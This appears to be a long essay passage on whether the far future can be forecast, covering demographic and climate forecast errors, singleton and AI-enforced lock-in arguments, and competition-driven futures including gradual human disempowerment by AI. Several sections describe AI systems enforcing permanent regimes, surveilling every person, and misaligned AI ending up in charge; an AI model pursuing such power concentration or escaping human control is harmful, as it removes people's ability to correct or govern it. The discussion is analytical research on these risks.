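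Much of this success comes from inertia, since most people alive today will still be alive in thirty years and demographers can count them. The National Research Council found that projections of the working-age population in large regions were within 2% of the truth. Projections of people not yet born were much worse. For Europe and North America, forecasts made 15 years ahead overestimated the number of children under five by 12%. They also underestimated the number of people over 80 by 12%, because people lived longer than demographers expected.

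The world total was also more accurate because errors in different countries cancelled out. Thirty years ahead, the average error for a single country was 17%, and some forecasts were wrong by more than half. For planners in those countries, an accurate world total would have been little help.

But the errors didn't cancel as well as independent errors would have. A 1972 forecast of countries' populations in the year 2000 was off by an average of 18% per country, whether too high or too low. Even with underestimates offsetting overestimates, the forecasts averaged 8% too high. Independent errors of this size in, say, 150 countries would typically have averaged within about 2% of zero. Demographers had made some of the same mistakes nearly everywhere. The Council attributes the high world forecasts mainly to fertility in several countries falling faster than anyone expected.

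There are good reasons why demographers' forecasts might be wrong for many countries at once. *Demographic Transitions Across Time and Space* (Delventhal, Fernández-Villaverde and Guner, 2024) finds that a country is more likely to begin its move to small families once others have begun theirs. *Demographic Transitions* (Fernández-Villaverde and Guner, 2026) shows that later transitions have also been much faster than earlier ones, so a forecaster who assumes that the next country will follow the pace of the last one will predict too slow a change.

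*Beyond Six Billion* appeared just as demographers were trying to quantify how strongly forecast errors are correlated between countries. *Regional Probabilistic Fertility Forecasting by Modeling Between-Country Correlations* (2012) describes a 2001 study that combined projections so that forecast errors had an overall correlation of 0.5 or 0.7. If these assumed values were right and every country counted equally, all the world's countries together would count as no more than two independent countries at 0.5 and fewer than one and a half at 0.7.

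Fertility is surprising forecasters again. In 2019 the UN expected world population to reach 10.9 billion in 2100 and keep growing. Three years later it expected a peak of about 10.4 billion in the mid-2080s. In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argued that even the lower forecast was far too high. According to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, their work implies a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, while the UN's central forecast is still about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

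Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick write in their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), that world fertility is probably already below replacement, the level at which each generation just replaces itself. IntelliNews reports that the UN doesn't expect this for another two decades. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick split fertility in 236 countries into a part that all countries share and a separate trend for each one. The shared part peaked in 1978. Fertility is now falling because of the separate trends, of which 219 are negative and none is levelling off.

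The trends this model calls "separate" are not independent in the way a forecaster needs. If each had been equally likely to go up or down, independently of the rest, only about 118 would have been negative. Anyone who expected fertility to level off would have been wrong in the same direction almost everywhere, so adding up more countries would not have helped. Inertia still makes population somewhat easier to forecast. Even on the lower forecast, the population keeps growing for thirty years after fertility falls below replacement, because so many young people have yet to have children.

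### Physics and other people's emissions

A climate forecast starts with an assumption about future emissions. From this, scientists work out the *forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other influences cause. The physics in the model then determines how much warming follows. If the forecast turns out wrong, scientists can check whether the error came from their assumption about people's emissions or from their understanding of the climate.

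*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the actual warming up to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. Ten of the 17 were consistent with the actual warming. The paper then compared warming per unit of forcing, which largely removes the effect of mistakes about emissions, and 14 of the 17 were consistent on this measure.

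A famous example is the 1988 climate model by the NASA scientist James Hansen and colleagues, which featured in testimony to the US Congress. They ran it with three emissions paths and called the middle one "perhaps the most plausible". On that path, the model overestimated later warming by about 54%. But the assumed forcing rose 27% faster than the real forcing, mainly because Hansen's team expected too much methane and too many halocarbons. Halocarbons include CFCs, which governments agreed to restrict in 1987 and later phased out. With the right forcing, the model would have overestimated warming by roughly 21% (1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21). More than half of the error therefore came from the assumptions about gases, and Hausfather and colleagues judge the remaining error small enough to be consistent with observations.

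The rise from ten to 14 is not enough to show that other people's choices caused four of the seven failures, because some modellers also made mistakes of their own. Some early modellers left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forecasts too cool. Several also ignored the delay that comes from heating the oceans and assumed that the atmosphere warms immediately, which made their forecasts too warm. The two mistakes roughly cancelled out by luck, so correcting the forcing exposed the second one. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no warming. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction. Emissions explain some of the best-known failures, but correcting for them did not improve the typical old forecast.

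People's choices should account for more of the uncertainty over a century. Uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds stays roughly the same in percentage terms, while the paths that emissions might take spread further apart every year. As an invented example, suppose the response to forcing is uncertain by 20% at any horizon, while forcing itself is uncertain by 5% ten years ahead and 50% eighty years ahead. If the two are independent, their variances add. People's choices then account for 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.2²), or 6%, of the variance at ten years and 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.2²), or 86%, at eighty.

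*The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (2009), by the climate scientists Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton, splits the uncertainty in climate predictions into natural fluctuations, disagreements between models, and differences between emissions scenarios. For the world's average temperature, the scenarios contribute little uncertainty in the first couple of decades but are the largest source by the end of the century. Their share depends on which scenarios researchers include, and researchers usually don't assign them probabilities. If governments' policies have already made the highest emissions path very unlikely, a calculation that includes it will overstate the uncertainty.

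Climate scientists can publish a separate projection for each emissions scenario without forecasting what people will do. An engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall for 2100 has to make that forecast, because the wall can have only one height. If a single authority could set every country's emissions and kept to its plan for eighty years, the engineer could skip most of this guesswork, but would still have to allow for uncertainty about how the climate responds.

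## The view that the far future is foreseeable only if one power controls it

Some people think the far future as a whole is like the sea-wall engineer's problem. Nobody can foresee it while many powers compete, they say, but it would become foreseeable if one power took control and kept it. The argument runs:

1. A singleton, Bostrom's word for such a power, has no rival that can overrule it.
2. So on the matters it controls, what happens depends on what it wants and what it is able to do.
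3. If its aims and abilities stay the same, someone who knows them can forecast those matters for as long as it lasts.
4. If several powers share control, a forecaster must also know what bargains they will strike, which wars they will fight and who will succeed them.
5. Nobody can know those things centuries ahead.
6. So the far future is foreseeable only if one power controls it.

People who write about singletons mostly defend steps 1 to 3. The claim that the far future is foreseeable only if one power controls it depends on steps 4 and 5, which some of the same writers give reasons to doubt.

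If the first three steps are right, a distant date could be easier to forecast than a near one. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives the example of a traveller who could be anywhere an hour after setting out but will predictably be at her destination after five hours. The long-term results of a singleton with fixed aims would be predictable in the same way, if the forecaster knew those aims.

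### Bostrom's case for a stable singleton

Bostrom argues that a singleton could hold a course because it could solve coordination problems that separate powers can't. Countries in an arms race may all want to stop, but none dares to stop first. A singleton could forbid the race. It could also change which kinds of behaviour are rewarded, so that competition didn't lead to an outcome nobody wanted. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* likewise lists world government as one of three things that could stop competition from deciding the future, along with strong coordination between powers and a strong advantage for defenders.

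Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually. People have moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now international bodies, and he extends the trend one step further. Such extrapolations can fail without warning, and he accepts that technology could make a singleton more or less likely. Better surveillance would make one easier to create, while wider use of cryptography might make some kinds harder.

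He says much less about why a singleton might last, mentioning only that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could let it prevent challenges from within. He doesn't explain how a government would keep the same aims for a thousand years.

### Preserving a set of values

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, is the fullest attempt to explain this view. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let people build institutions that pursue a chosen set of values for at least millions of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They define lock-in as an event after which the long-run form of some feature of the world, notably uncertain before, is much less so. Every lock-in, on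 this definition, makes something about the future more foreseeable, at least to a very well-informed observer.

Later generations now inherit constitutions as text, and judges have to guess what the founders would have thought about cases they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a whole mind instead, such as an emulated human brain or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders.

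Computers could keep several copies of the mind and correct any copy that differed from the majority. Suppose each copy of a given piece of data has a 1% chance of being wrong by the next check. With three copies, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3(0.01)²(0.99) + (0.01)³, or about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance of a wrong majority is about 0.001%. As with the forecasts for households, this works only if the errors are independent. A meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would need copies on several continents and eventually on other planets.

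Leaders also die, and their successors want different things. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

The evidence on how much rulers' deaths matter is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Both could be right, since most dictators may lose power in some other way, while the few who die in office are succeeded by people with different ideas.

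Finnveden and colleagues also see a problem with running a state on copies of one person. People's goals are partly about themselves, so each copy would want its own happiness, and the copies could end up in conflict. A Politburo made up of copies of Stalin, for example, seems unlikely to be very stable. Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems designed for the job to work better.

### Keeping the values from drifting

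Even a perfectly stored AI has to keep learning about the world, and that learning might change its values. MacAskill describes how a dominant power might deal with this. It would train an AGI to enforce a constitution, and make military and police robots obey that constitution. It would periodically reload the original AGI to check that the working versions, which had gone on learning, still had the same goals. MacAskill compares reloading the original to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them about the US Constitution.

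Someone would have to brief the ghosts on the centuries they had missed, and the choice of what to tell them could affect the answer. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore wake many copies, brief each one differently and let them compare conclusions. If the copies still disagreed, a cautious institution could avoid the question. In the extreme, it could ban philosophy that might unsettle its values and halt technological progress so that no new questions came up, which would make the society very easy to forecast.

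### Keeping power

An institution also has to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then build enough loyal AI systems to outnumber everyone else and, if necessary, assign one to watch each person.

In 2022, computing power that probably matched a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. Using it to watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, several times the world's average income. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Another decade of such declines would cut the yearly cost to between about $300 and $15,000. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that much lighter surveillance, aimed mainly at dangerous weapons and unauthorised space travel, would be enough. Their main doubt is about hacking, which might do more damage in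 a world with centralised power.

The institution wouldn't need all this at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who can secure their power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use those to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Longer periods are not enough by themselves, however. Suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each period. The first seven periods cover 1,270 years, and the leaders' chance of lasting through all of them is 0.9⁷, or 48%. Their chance of lasting through the first ten, which cover 10,230 years, is 35%, and it keeps falling towards zero as more periods pass. If the leaders also halve the risk with each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, their chance of survival levels off at about 81%.

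More generally, if h(t) is the yearly rate at which a regime of age t loses power, its chance of lasting until time T is

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

As MacAskill points out, a regime has some chance of lasting forever only if this integral stays finite as T grows. Roughly, the risk has to fall faster than 1/t, so when a regime is ten times older, its annual risk must be less than a tenth of what it was. A regime that fails this condition can still last well into the far future, as the 48% chance of surviving 1,270 years shows.

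### Which steps are engineering and which are politics

| Step | Kind of claim | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Store values without errors | Engineering | Many copies that don't fail together |
| Build AI that pursues those values | Engineering | A solution to the alignment problem |
| Stop the values from drifting | Mostly engineering | Resets and checks, and perhaps limits on learning |
| Survive natural disasters | Engineering | Backups, and power that doesn't depend on sunlight |
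| Become dominant | Political | Victory over rivals, or their consent |
| Choose values and decide to fix them | Political | Leaders who want permanence and agree on what to preserve |
| Stay dominant | Both | Loyal machines, and no rival outside their reach |

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid. They are less sure about drift and about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. But they point out that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem. Human-level AI would be enough, and a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods because it could ban competing systems. If nobody solves alignment, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, in which case the lasting values may not be any human's.

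They claim much less about the political steps. They ask what such an institution could do if a large majority of the major powers backed it, and only briefly discuss whether anyone would want to build one. They concede that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution they couldn't later change. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because of lock-in. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and listed it among the weakest points of his argument.

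MacAskill goes further. He thinks it reasonably likely that events in our lifetimes will have lasting and predictable effects on the long-run future, because AGI may come soon and leaders will want to use it to stay in power. He argues that rulers have always tried to entrench themselves, and that keeping power helps them protect whatever they value. But history is better evidence that rulers want to entrench themselves than that they can. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years. Finnveden and colleagues reply that foreign armies destroyed it, and that a world government would have no foreign armies to fear. That is true, but it applies only after someone has created a world government.

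### The contest to become the singleton

No singleton exists yet, so anyone forecasting its behaviour today must first forecast who will create it. That depends on a contest among companies, governments and alliances, involving all the bargains and conflicts that, according to step 4, nobody can foresee.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how an AGI project might become a world government without anyone having planned one. If the first AGI rapidly improved into something far more capable, the project that built it might be able to disarm every other military. A private company would be the least likely to reach that point, because its own government could monitor it and take it over. Other countries might threaten a government project with war, or cut off its supply of chip-making components, until it shared its AI. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain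 would be harder to stop. Forethought also warns that the prospect of a world government could lead excluded countries to steal the AI, cut corners on safety or launch missile strikes.

Suppose five contenders were equally likely to win control, and each would predictably pursue different aims for a thousand years. Even a forecaster who knew exactly what each contender wanted would have only a one in five chance of naming the right future before the contest, but could be nearly certain afterwards. The singleton makes the future foreseeable from the day it takes over, which doesn't help people who have to plan before then.

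MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in a slot. This is a good reason to expect that history might settle. But no one can know in advance which slot the ball will settle in, whereas the friends of Bostrom's traveller can know her destination before she arrives.

Even knowing who wins might not be enough to foresee the far future. MacAskill notes that a dictator could later give up power or think hard about their values and change them. He considers this unlikely, because a dictator would face no pressure to justify their views to anyone who disagreed.

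People can also shape the aims of a singleton they did not foresee. MacAskill suggests that if the United States reaches superintelligence first and builds its constitutional values into lasting institutions, the Founding Fathers will have steered the far future in a direction they would have liked, even though they could not have predicted superintelligence.

### Disagreement inside a singleton

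A democratic world republic would count as a singleton, but its parties and regions would want different things, so it would not have the single set of aims that step 2 assumes. A forecaster would have to predict how they would bargain, just as with separate states. The republic could rule out a war between sovereign powers, but nobody could say what its voters would want in the year 2700.

Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that can change only through a few approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection. People could then foresee that there would be elections but not who would win them. So the more a singleton lets its people change their minds, the less a forecaster can predict about what it will do.

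MacAskill describes how a dictator could get around this. After AGI, most new minds would probably be digital, and their makers could choose what those minds wanted. A dictator could fill the world with people who sincerely supported the regime and so wouldn't need to be watched. This would make the future more predictable by getting rid of the people who might have disagreed.

### Could several powers do it?

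The conclusion is also false if separate powers can make parts of the far future foreseeable. MacAskill thinks two countries could sign a treaty and have AGI enforce it indefinitely. Each country would need to verify that all military and police AI on both sides was built to uphold the treaty, which would require much better methods of reading an AI's goals from its internal workings. A forecaster could then predict whatever the treaty covered by reading its text, even though there would still be two powers.

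Countries might have a reason to sign a deal before they know who will win. Suppose the United States and China each have a 50% chance of ending up with everything. If the second half of the world's resources is worth less to each of them than the first half, both should prefer a guaranteed half to the gamble. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* makes this case and compares such a deal to insurance, which has to be bought before the loss. One reader objected that powerful parties have often broken deals once they no longer needed them. Forethought hopes that AI could monitor and enforce the terms, but that would work only if the enforcement were in place before either side was far enough ahead to ignore it.

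Powers might also stay separate because none can conquer another. MacAskill thinks star systems are probably easier to defend than to attack, since an attacker would have to cross many light-years in plain view and might have to fly through clouds of dust at close to the speed of light. If so, whoever settled a system first could hold it indefinitely. A forecaster would know who owned each system, but not how the owners would use it. MacAskill says this wouldn't amount to lock-in, because ideas could still spread between systems.

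Riedel seems to have moved away from the singleton. According to *What is lock-in*, in 2021 he defined values as locked in if an AGI singleton holds them and they never change. The broader definition in *AGI and Lock-in* doesn't require a singleton. One example is a future in which independent groups set off into space in different directions and nobody can ever coordinate them again. A forecaster could then be confident that no single power would ever govern all the groups.

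A defender of this view might reply that a treaty binding everyone would itself be a singleton. Bostrom's definition allows this in some cases, since he counts even a self-enforcing moral code if it coordinates the whole world. But if every arrangement that fixes the future counts as a singleton, the view amounts to little more than the claim that the future is foreseeable when something has fixed it. If "one power" means one ruler or government, the view is a substantive claim, and a treaty of this kind would refute it if anyone could make one work. Forecasts from physical limits, such as the one about energy use and the Sun's output, would also refute it, because they hold however many powers there are.

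### The case for keeping power dispersed

Those who have done most to explain how a singleton could last also worry about what it might do. Bostrom writes that if a state goes bad, other states can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or give its people an example to copy. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to do any of this, and the whole civilisation would go bad with it.

MacAskill adds that the people most likely to become world dictators are more often sadistic or psychopathic than other people, and might torture their enemies for fun. Finnveden and colleagues warn that permanently fixing bad values could be an existential catastrophe. They add that some of their own methods, such as repeatedly resetting minds, could be seriously wrong if those minds had moral standing.

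So MacAskill recommends keeping power divided. He suggests that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, that several branches of government oversee it, and that developers build AI systems that refuse to help with coups. If a world government emerges, Forethought would prefer that a coalition of democracies form it, under an agreement that expires after a set number of years. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while then including all eight billion multiplies it by only another 80. Forethought would also fix each country's share of the votes, because a country that could mass-produce digital citizens might otherwise win every election.

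These proposals would make the far future harder to foresee, and their supporters think that is worth it. Keeping power divided for long enough is difficult, though. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if society has a fixed chance each year of falling into a state that nobody can leave, it will eventually fall into one. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% within a thousand years. Keeping power dispersed for that long would require a lasting way to stop anyone from seizing it, which would itself be a form of lock-in.

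## The view that competition makes the far future foreseeable but not chosen

When power stays divided, rivals keep competing, and some people think this competition makes the far future foreseeable. If nobody can restrain it, the habits and institutions that spread best come to dominate, whatever anyone planned. A forecaster could then ignore people's plans and ask which habits and institutions would spread best. Biologists already reason this way. Knowing only that an island is cold, they can guess that its mammals have thick fur.

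This view combines claims made by different people. Hanson argues that competition makes parts of the distant future predictable. Assadi argues that competition may lead to a future almost nobody would have chosen, but doesn't claim that anyone can say exactly what that future will be.

### How a small advantage spreads

Suppose one farm in a million has an unusual practice, and farms with the practice leave 1% more successors per generation than farms without it. The ratio of farms with the practice to farms without it then grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. The practice reaches half of all farms when that ratio reaches 1, which takes

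n = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.01) ≈ 1,390 generations

For about half of that time, fewer than one farm in a thousand has the practice, so hardly anyone would notice it. At 25 years a generation, the process takes about 35,000 years. An advantage of 10% would cut this to 145 generations, or about 3,600 years. People can also copy a neighbour without waiting for a new generation, and Boyd, Richerson and Henrich point out in *The cultural evolution of technology* that culture produces useful tools much faster than genes do. If firms copied each other's methods once a year, the process would take 1,390 years with a 1% advantage.

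A tiny mistake about the starting state eventually ruined the forecast in Lorenz's simulated weather, but such a mistake does little harm here. If the practice had been ten times rarer at the start, it would take about 230 more generations to reach half of all farms, and the result would be the same. However, the forecaster has to be right that the practice is an advantage and will remain one.

Luck matters most at the beginning. In a standard model from population genetics, a trait that starts with a single carrier and gives a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of taking over, because the first few carriers usually die out by chance. If the same trait appears independently 100 times, the chance that at least one lineage succeeds is 87%. So a forecaster might be confident that a practice will spread without knowing who will spread it.

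Selection is also more predictable when there are many competitors. A useless trait that begins in one of 200 states has a 0.5% chance of spreading to all of them by luck, and in the same model a trait that gives a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance. Among a handful of great powers, small advantages matter even less relative to luck.

### The rise of farming

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition has pushed it somewhere that hardly anyone would have chosen. It must differ greatly and lastingly from what the dominant actors would have chosen if they could have decided before the competition began. This excludes compromises that leave everyone slightly dissatisfied, and competition that someone set up on purpose, as when a government lets firms compete for customers. An evolutionary future may be good or bad.

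Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. A given area of land feeds more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than the people they displaced. Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

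Farming is a good example of an unchosen change but a weaker example of a foreseeable one. Someone who knew how much food each way of life produced might have predicted that farmers would win, but could hardly have predicted the writing, empires and steam engine that followed.

Farming did not end the process either, since industry later transformed the farming societies. Assadi describes two ways competition might have more permanent effects. If technology stops improving, whatever works best at that point could stay dominant indefinitely. Competition could also change what people want, so that even if their descendants gained control of the future, they would choose something their ancestors would have rejected.

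### What could stop competition

Assadi's three possible safeguards are world government, strong coordination between powers and a strong advantage for defenders. The historical evidence on whether a world government will form is mixed, since the largest political units have grown but no state has ever ruled the whole world. Conquest might become easier if economies grew unevenly. Britain went from about 1% of world output to about 15% by industrialising first, and a similar leap today could take a country from 15% to 95%. A world government would also have to last, and even a million years is only about a thousandth of the time that Earth is likely to remain habitable.

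Separate actors sometimes restrain themselves without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved to the next spot each day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Rival states find this harder, partly because they hide their strength from one another and can't bind themselves to keep a deal. Suppose two states agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed land 60–40 and avoid fighting, but the stronger state might then use its new land to demand the rest.

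Better technology could help with both problems. For instance, rivals could jointly build machines to enforce a treaty, though Assadi warns that each side would have to trust the other's engineering. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software that appeared to check nuclear warheads correctly but secretly passed fakes. The winning program could accept an object containing very little fissile material as a real warhead, which would let a country pretend to disarm.

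If defence is strong enough, people can ignore their competitors. Before long-distance sailing, the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands could keep their way of life because no farmers could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the universe will have expanded so much that nothing can travel between groups of galaxies. People with unusual values might compete as hard as everyone else until they were safe, and only then start living as they wanted.

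### Multiplying the probabilities

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three safeguards are missing, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

With invented inputs of 60%, 70% and 60%, the result is 25%. This is a lower bound because a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition. Assadi would then reduce the result to account for the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. If that chance were 20%, the result would fall from 25% to 20%.

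Assadi concludes that ruling out an evolutionary future requires great confidence that at least one safeguard will exist, but not in any particular one. Someone who gave each safeguard a 78% chance of existing, assuming the earlier ones don't, would put the chance that none will exist at about 1%.

The 25% figure depends on the assumption that competition always wins without these safeguards. If competition decided the outcome in only half of those cases, and accidents or constant upheaval decided the rest, the figure would fall to about 13%, and the original product would no longer be a lower bound.

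### Racing to the stars

Assadi's calculation gives no indication of what an evolutionary future would look like. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, tried to work this out for the settlement of space. In his model, settlers send out "seeds", which land at "oases" such as stars, build up resources there and launch more seeds. If a colony has R resources to spend, each seed costs C, and it takes A seeds for one to survive the trip, the average number of successful new colonies it founds is

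G = R / (C × A)

Suppose G is 2 at the leading edge. Some settlers could then leave earlier or fly faster, lose more seeds on the way, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This continues until settlers move at the highest average speed that keeps G at 1. At that point, a colony that launches a thousand seeds would lose 999 of them on average.

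The forecaster doesn't need to know what the first settlers wanted, as long as they differed enough for some to race. Hanson (2008) uses this argument in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* to describe life a million years from now. Settlers at the edge devote almost nothing to luxuries and use up each oasis without caring what happens to it afterwards. To avoid Popper's problem of unforeseeable discoveries, Hanson assumes that technology has nearly stopped improving and is about the same for everyone. He also assumes that no central power restrains the settlers and that ships travel in fairly short hops. He gives at least a 5% chance that all his assumptions together fit at least 5% of our descendants, which he thinks would be very good for a forecast that far ahead.

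The length of the hops between settlements matters because selection needs many generations. *Space races*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that long-range settlement would involve few generations, so competition might favour different strategies. Crossing 100,000 light-years in hops of ten light-years takes 10,000 generations, enough for a strategy with a 1% advantage per generation to take over. With hops of 10,000 light-years, the crossing takes ten generations, and the same advantage raises the strategy's odds by only about a tenth.

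Even if all the assumptions hold, the forecast covers only a small part of the settled region. If the frontier is the outer 1% of a sphere's radius, it contains about 3% of the volume. In 1998 Hanson expected very few colonists to remain far behind the frontier. By 2008 he thought that if settlers diverted even a tiny share of their resources to staying put, their descendants could fill the abandoned regions. Racing selects only weakly against such a small diversion, so what these regions became would depend on arbitrary choices by settlers who had passed through long before. Hanson also thinks it is hard to say much about our descendants' music, languages or minds.

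### Why Hanson bets on competition

In his blog post *Will Design Escape Selection?*, Hanson says his work on the future has relied mostly on competition and selection. He thinks they best explain the broad trends of the past and doubts that planning will replace them, because coordinating a whole civilisation is difficult and complex institutions tend to decay. He expects a world government strong enough to manage competition would probably forbid interstellar settlement, because distant settlers could escape its control, and would then slowly decay and cause civilisation to decline too.

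In *Robin Hanson on Distant Futures and Aliens*, Hanson told the podcaster Wright that competition is among the most robust tools for predicting strange worlds. But he said that people a thousand years ago would have found the industrial revolution very hard to anticipate. That revolution happened in a world full of competing states and firms, so competition doesn't guarantee that the biggest changes will be foreseeable.

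Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) uses similar reasoning about "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that everything in the book depends on which people get emulated. He argued that if owners copied the most robot-like people and treated them as slaves, at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong. Selection can work only on the variants that exist, so when a few early choices determine those variants, a forecaster has to know about those choices.

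### Minds without anything to enjoy

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) considers how competition could change minds. Digital minds could copy themselves quickly and replace parts of themselves with more efficient ones. Those that spent resources on play, friendship or art might lose out to those that only worked. In his bleakest scenario, minds hand over one mental task after another to specialised programs until nobody is conscious, though the economy keeps growing. Bostrom doesn't predict this outcome, but he thinks only a singleton could reliably prevent it.

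These minds could evolve very fast. If they copied themselves every week and hobbies made them multiply 1% more slowly, a strain without hobbies could grow from one in a million to half the population in about 27 years.

However, selection acts on what agents do, whatever their reasons. Someone who wants to fill a galaxy with happy people could save, work and expand just as hard as someone who wants only to expand, then create the happy people once there was nothing left to compete for. Competition would put impatient agents at a disadvantage, whether or not they were kind. Bostrom's outcome requires the things people value to be a handicap while agents are still competing. Consciousness might be one, but nobody knows whether conscious minds need more resources than unconscious ones to do complex work.

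### Losing influence gradually

Competition could also take control away from people much sooner. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen through ordinary improvements in AI, without any AI system plotting to seize power. They think economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. A government that depends on taxing wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. If most of its revenue came from taxing AI companies' profits, it would have much less reason to care what citizens wanted. Strikes would also achieve little if employers could replace the strikers with software.

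A firm whose managers check every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide, so each firm has a reason to hand over control even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. Kulveit and colleagues expect that those who resist will eventually lose their place to those who don't. In their milder scenario, people grow richer but steadily lose influence. For example, if people's total income grows by 3% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%, after fifty years they have over four times as much income, but their share of the economy has fallen by 96%. In the worse scenario, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

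Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes things worse, and so depicts society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. People would interpret what was happening, form movements and fight over it. Their expectations could change the outcome before the technology arrived, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore expects many possible futures, including some in which current trends reverse.

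Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the politicians and the culture that might otherwise restrain them. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect opposition, but not to expect it to succeed everywhere. A movement that restricted AI in one country could leave that country behind its rivals, unless one of Assadi's three safeguards protected it. The objection is stronger against the claim that the outcome is foreseeable. If opposition can change the outcome, a forecaster needs to know who will organise it and when, and can't infer that from selection.

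Another possible reply is that people could give up the work but keep control by owning AI systems that compete on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. They expect AI labour to be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee, and they think whole economies and governments could still drift away from what people want even if each system followed its designer's intentions.

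### When selection is too slow

The mathematics of selection depends on an advantage lasting. Suppose a practice gives a 1% advantage for a hundred generations, and then new technology turns it into a 1% disadvantage for the next hundred. Its odds are multiplied by 1.01¹⁰⁰ × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.99, which leaves them almost unchanged. Assadi accepts that rapid technological change has prevented this kind of takeover in recent history, and expects selection to matter more if technology slows down. So the argument may work better for the very distant future than for the next few centuries.

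Selection on culture also requires varied practices that people pass on fairly faithfully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* notes that many theorists look for biology's variation, heritability and selection in culture, but that drawing the analogy doesn't settle the philosophical questions about it. Hanson himself thinks selection on deep cultural norms has become weak. In *Our Big Oops*, he says that hundreds of thousands of separate peasant cultures have given way to a single elite world culture, and that cultures now rarely die. Norms can therefore drift for a long time without any rival replacing them.

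Hanson still makes a forecast, based on differences in fertility, which he thinks are the main pressure left. In it, small religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, which have been doubling every twenty years, come to dominate the world within a few centuries. A group of two million doubling at that rate would pass eight billion in 240 years. But that takes twelve doublings, with few members leaving and no change in how many children they have. He also expects the winners to become rich and peaceful and then start drifting too, so his forecast doesn't lead to a stable end.

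Some institutions have lasted although they don't seem especially advantageous in competition. Assadi mentions political constitutions and features of the world religions. A defender of the selection argument could say that these religions spread because they encouraged large families or made believers trust each other. That might explain why successful religions have some things in common, but not why one has its main day of worship on Friday and another on Sunday. Competition alone also doesn't settle which of several stable outcomes people end up with, such as driving on the left or driving on the right.

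A forecaster also has to know what is competing. If the main competitors are firms, selection may favour whatever makes money, even if it weakens the country they operate in, whereas if they are countries, it may favour governments that keep such firms under control. Hanson says that one of the biggest unanswered questions is what the main competing units of the future will be.

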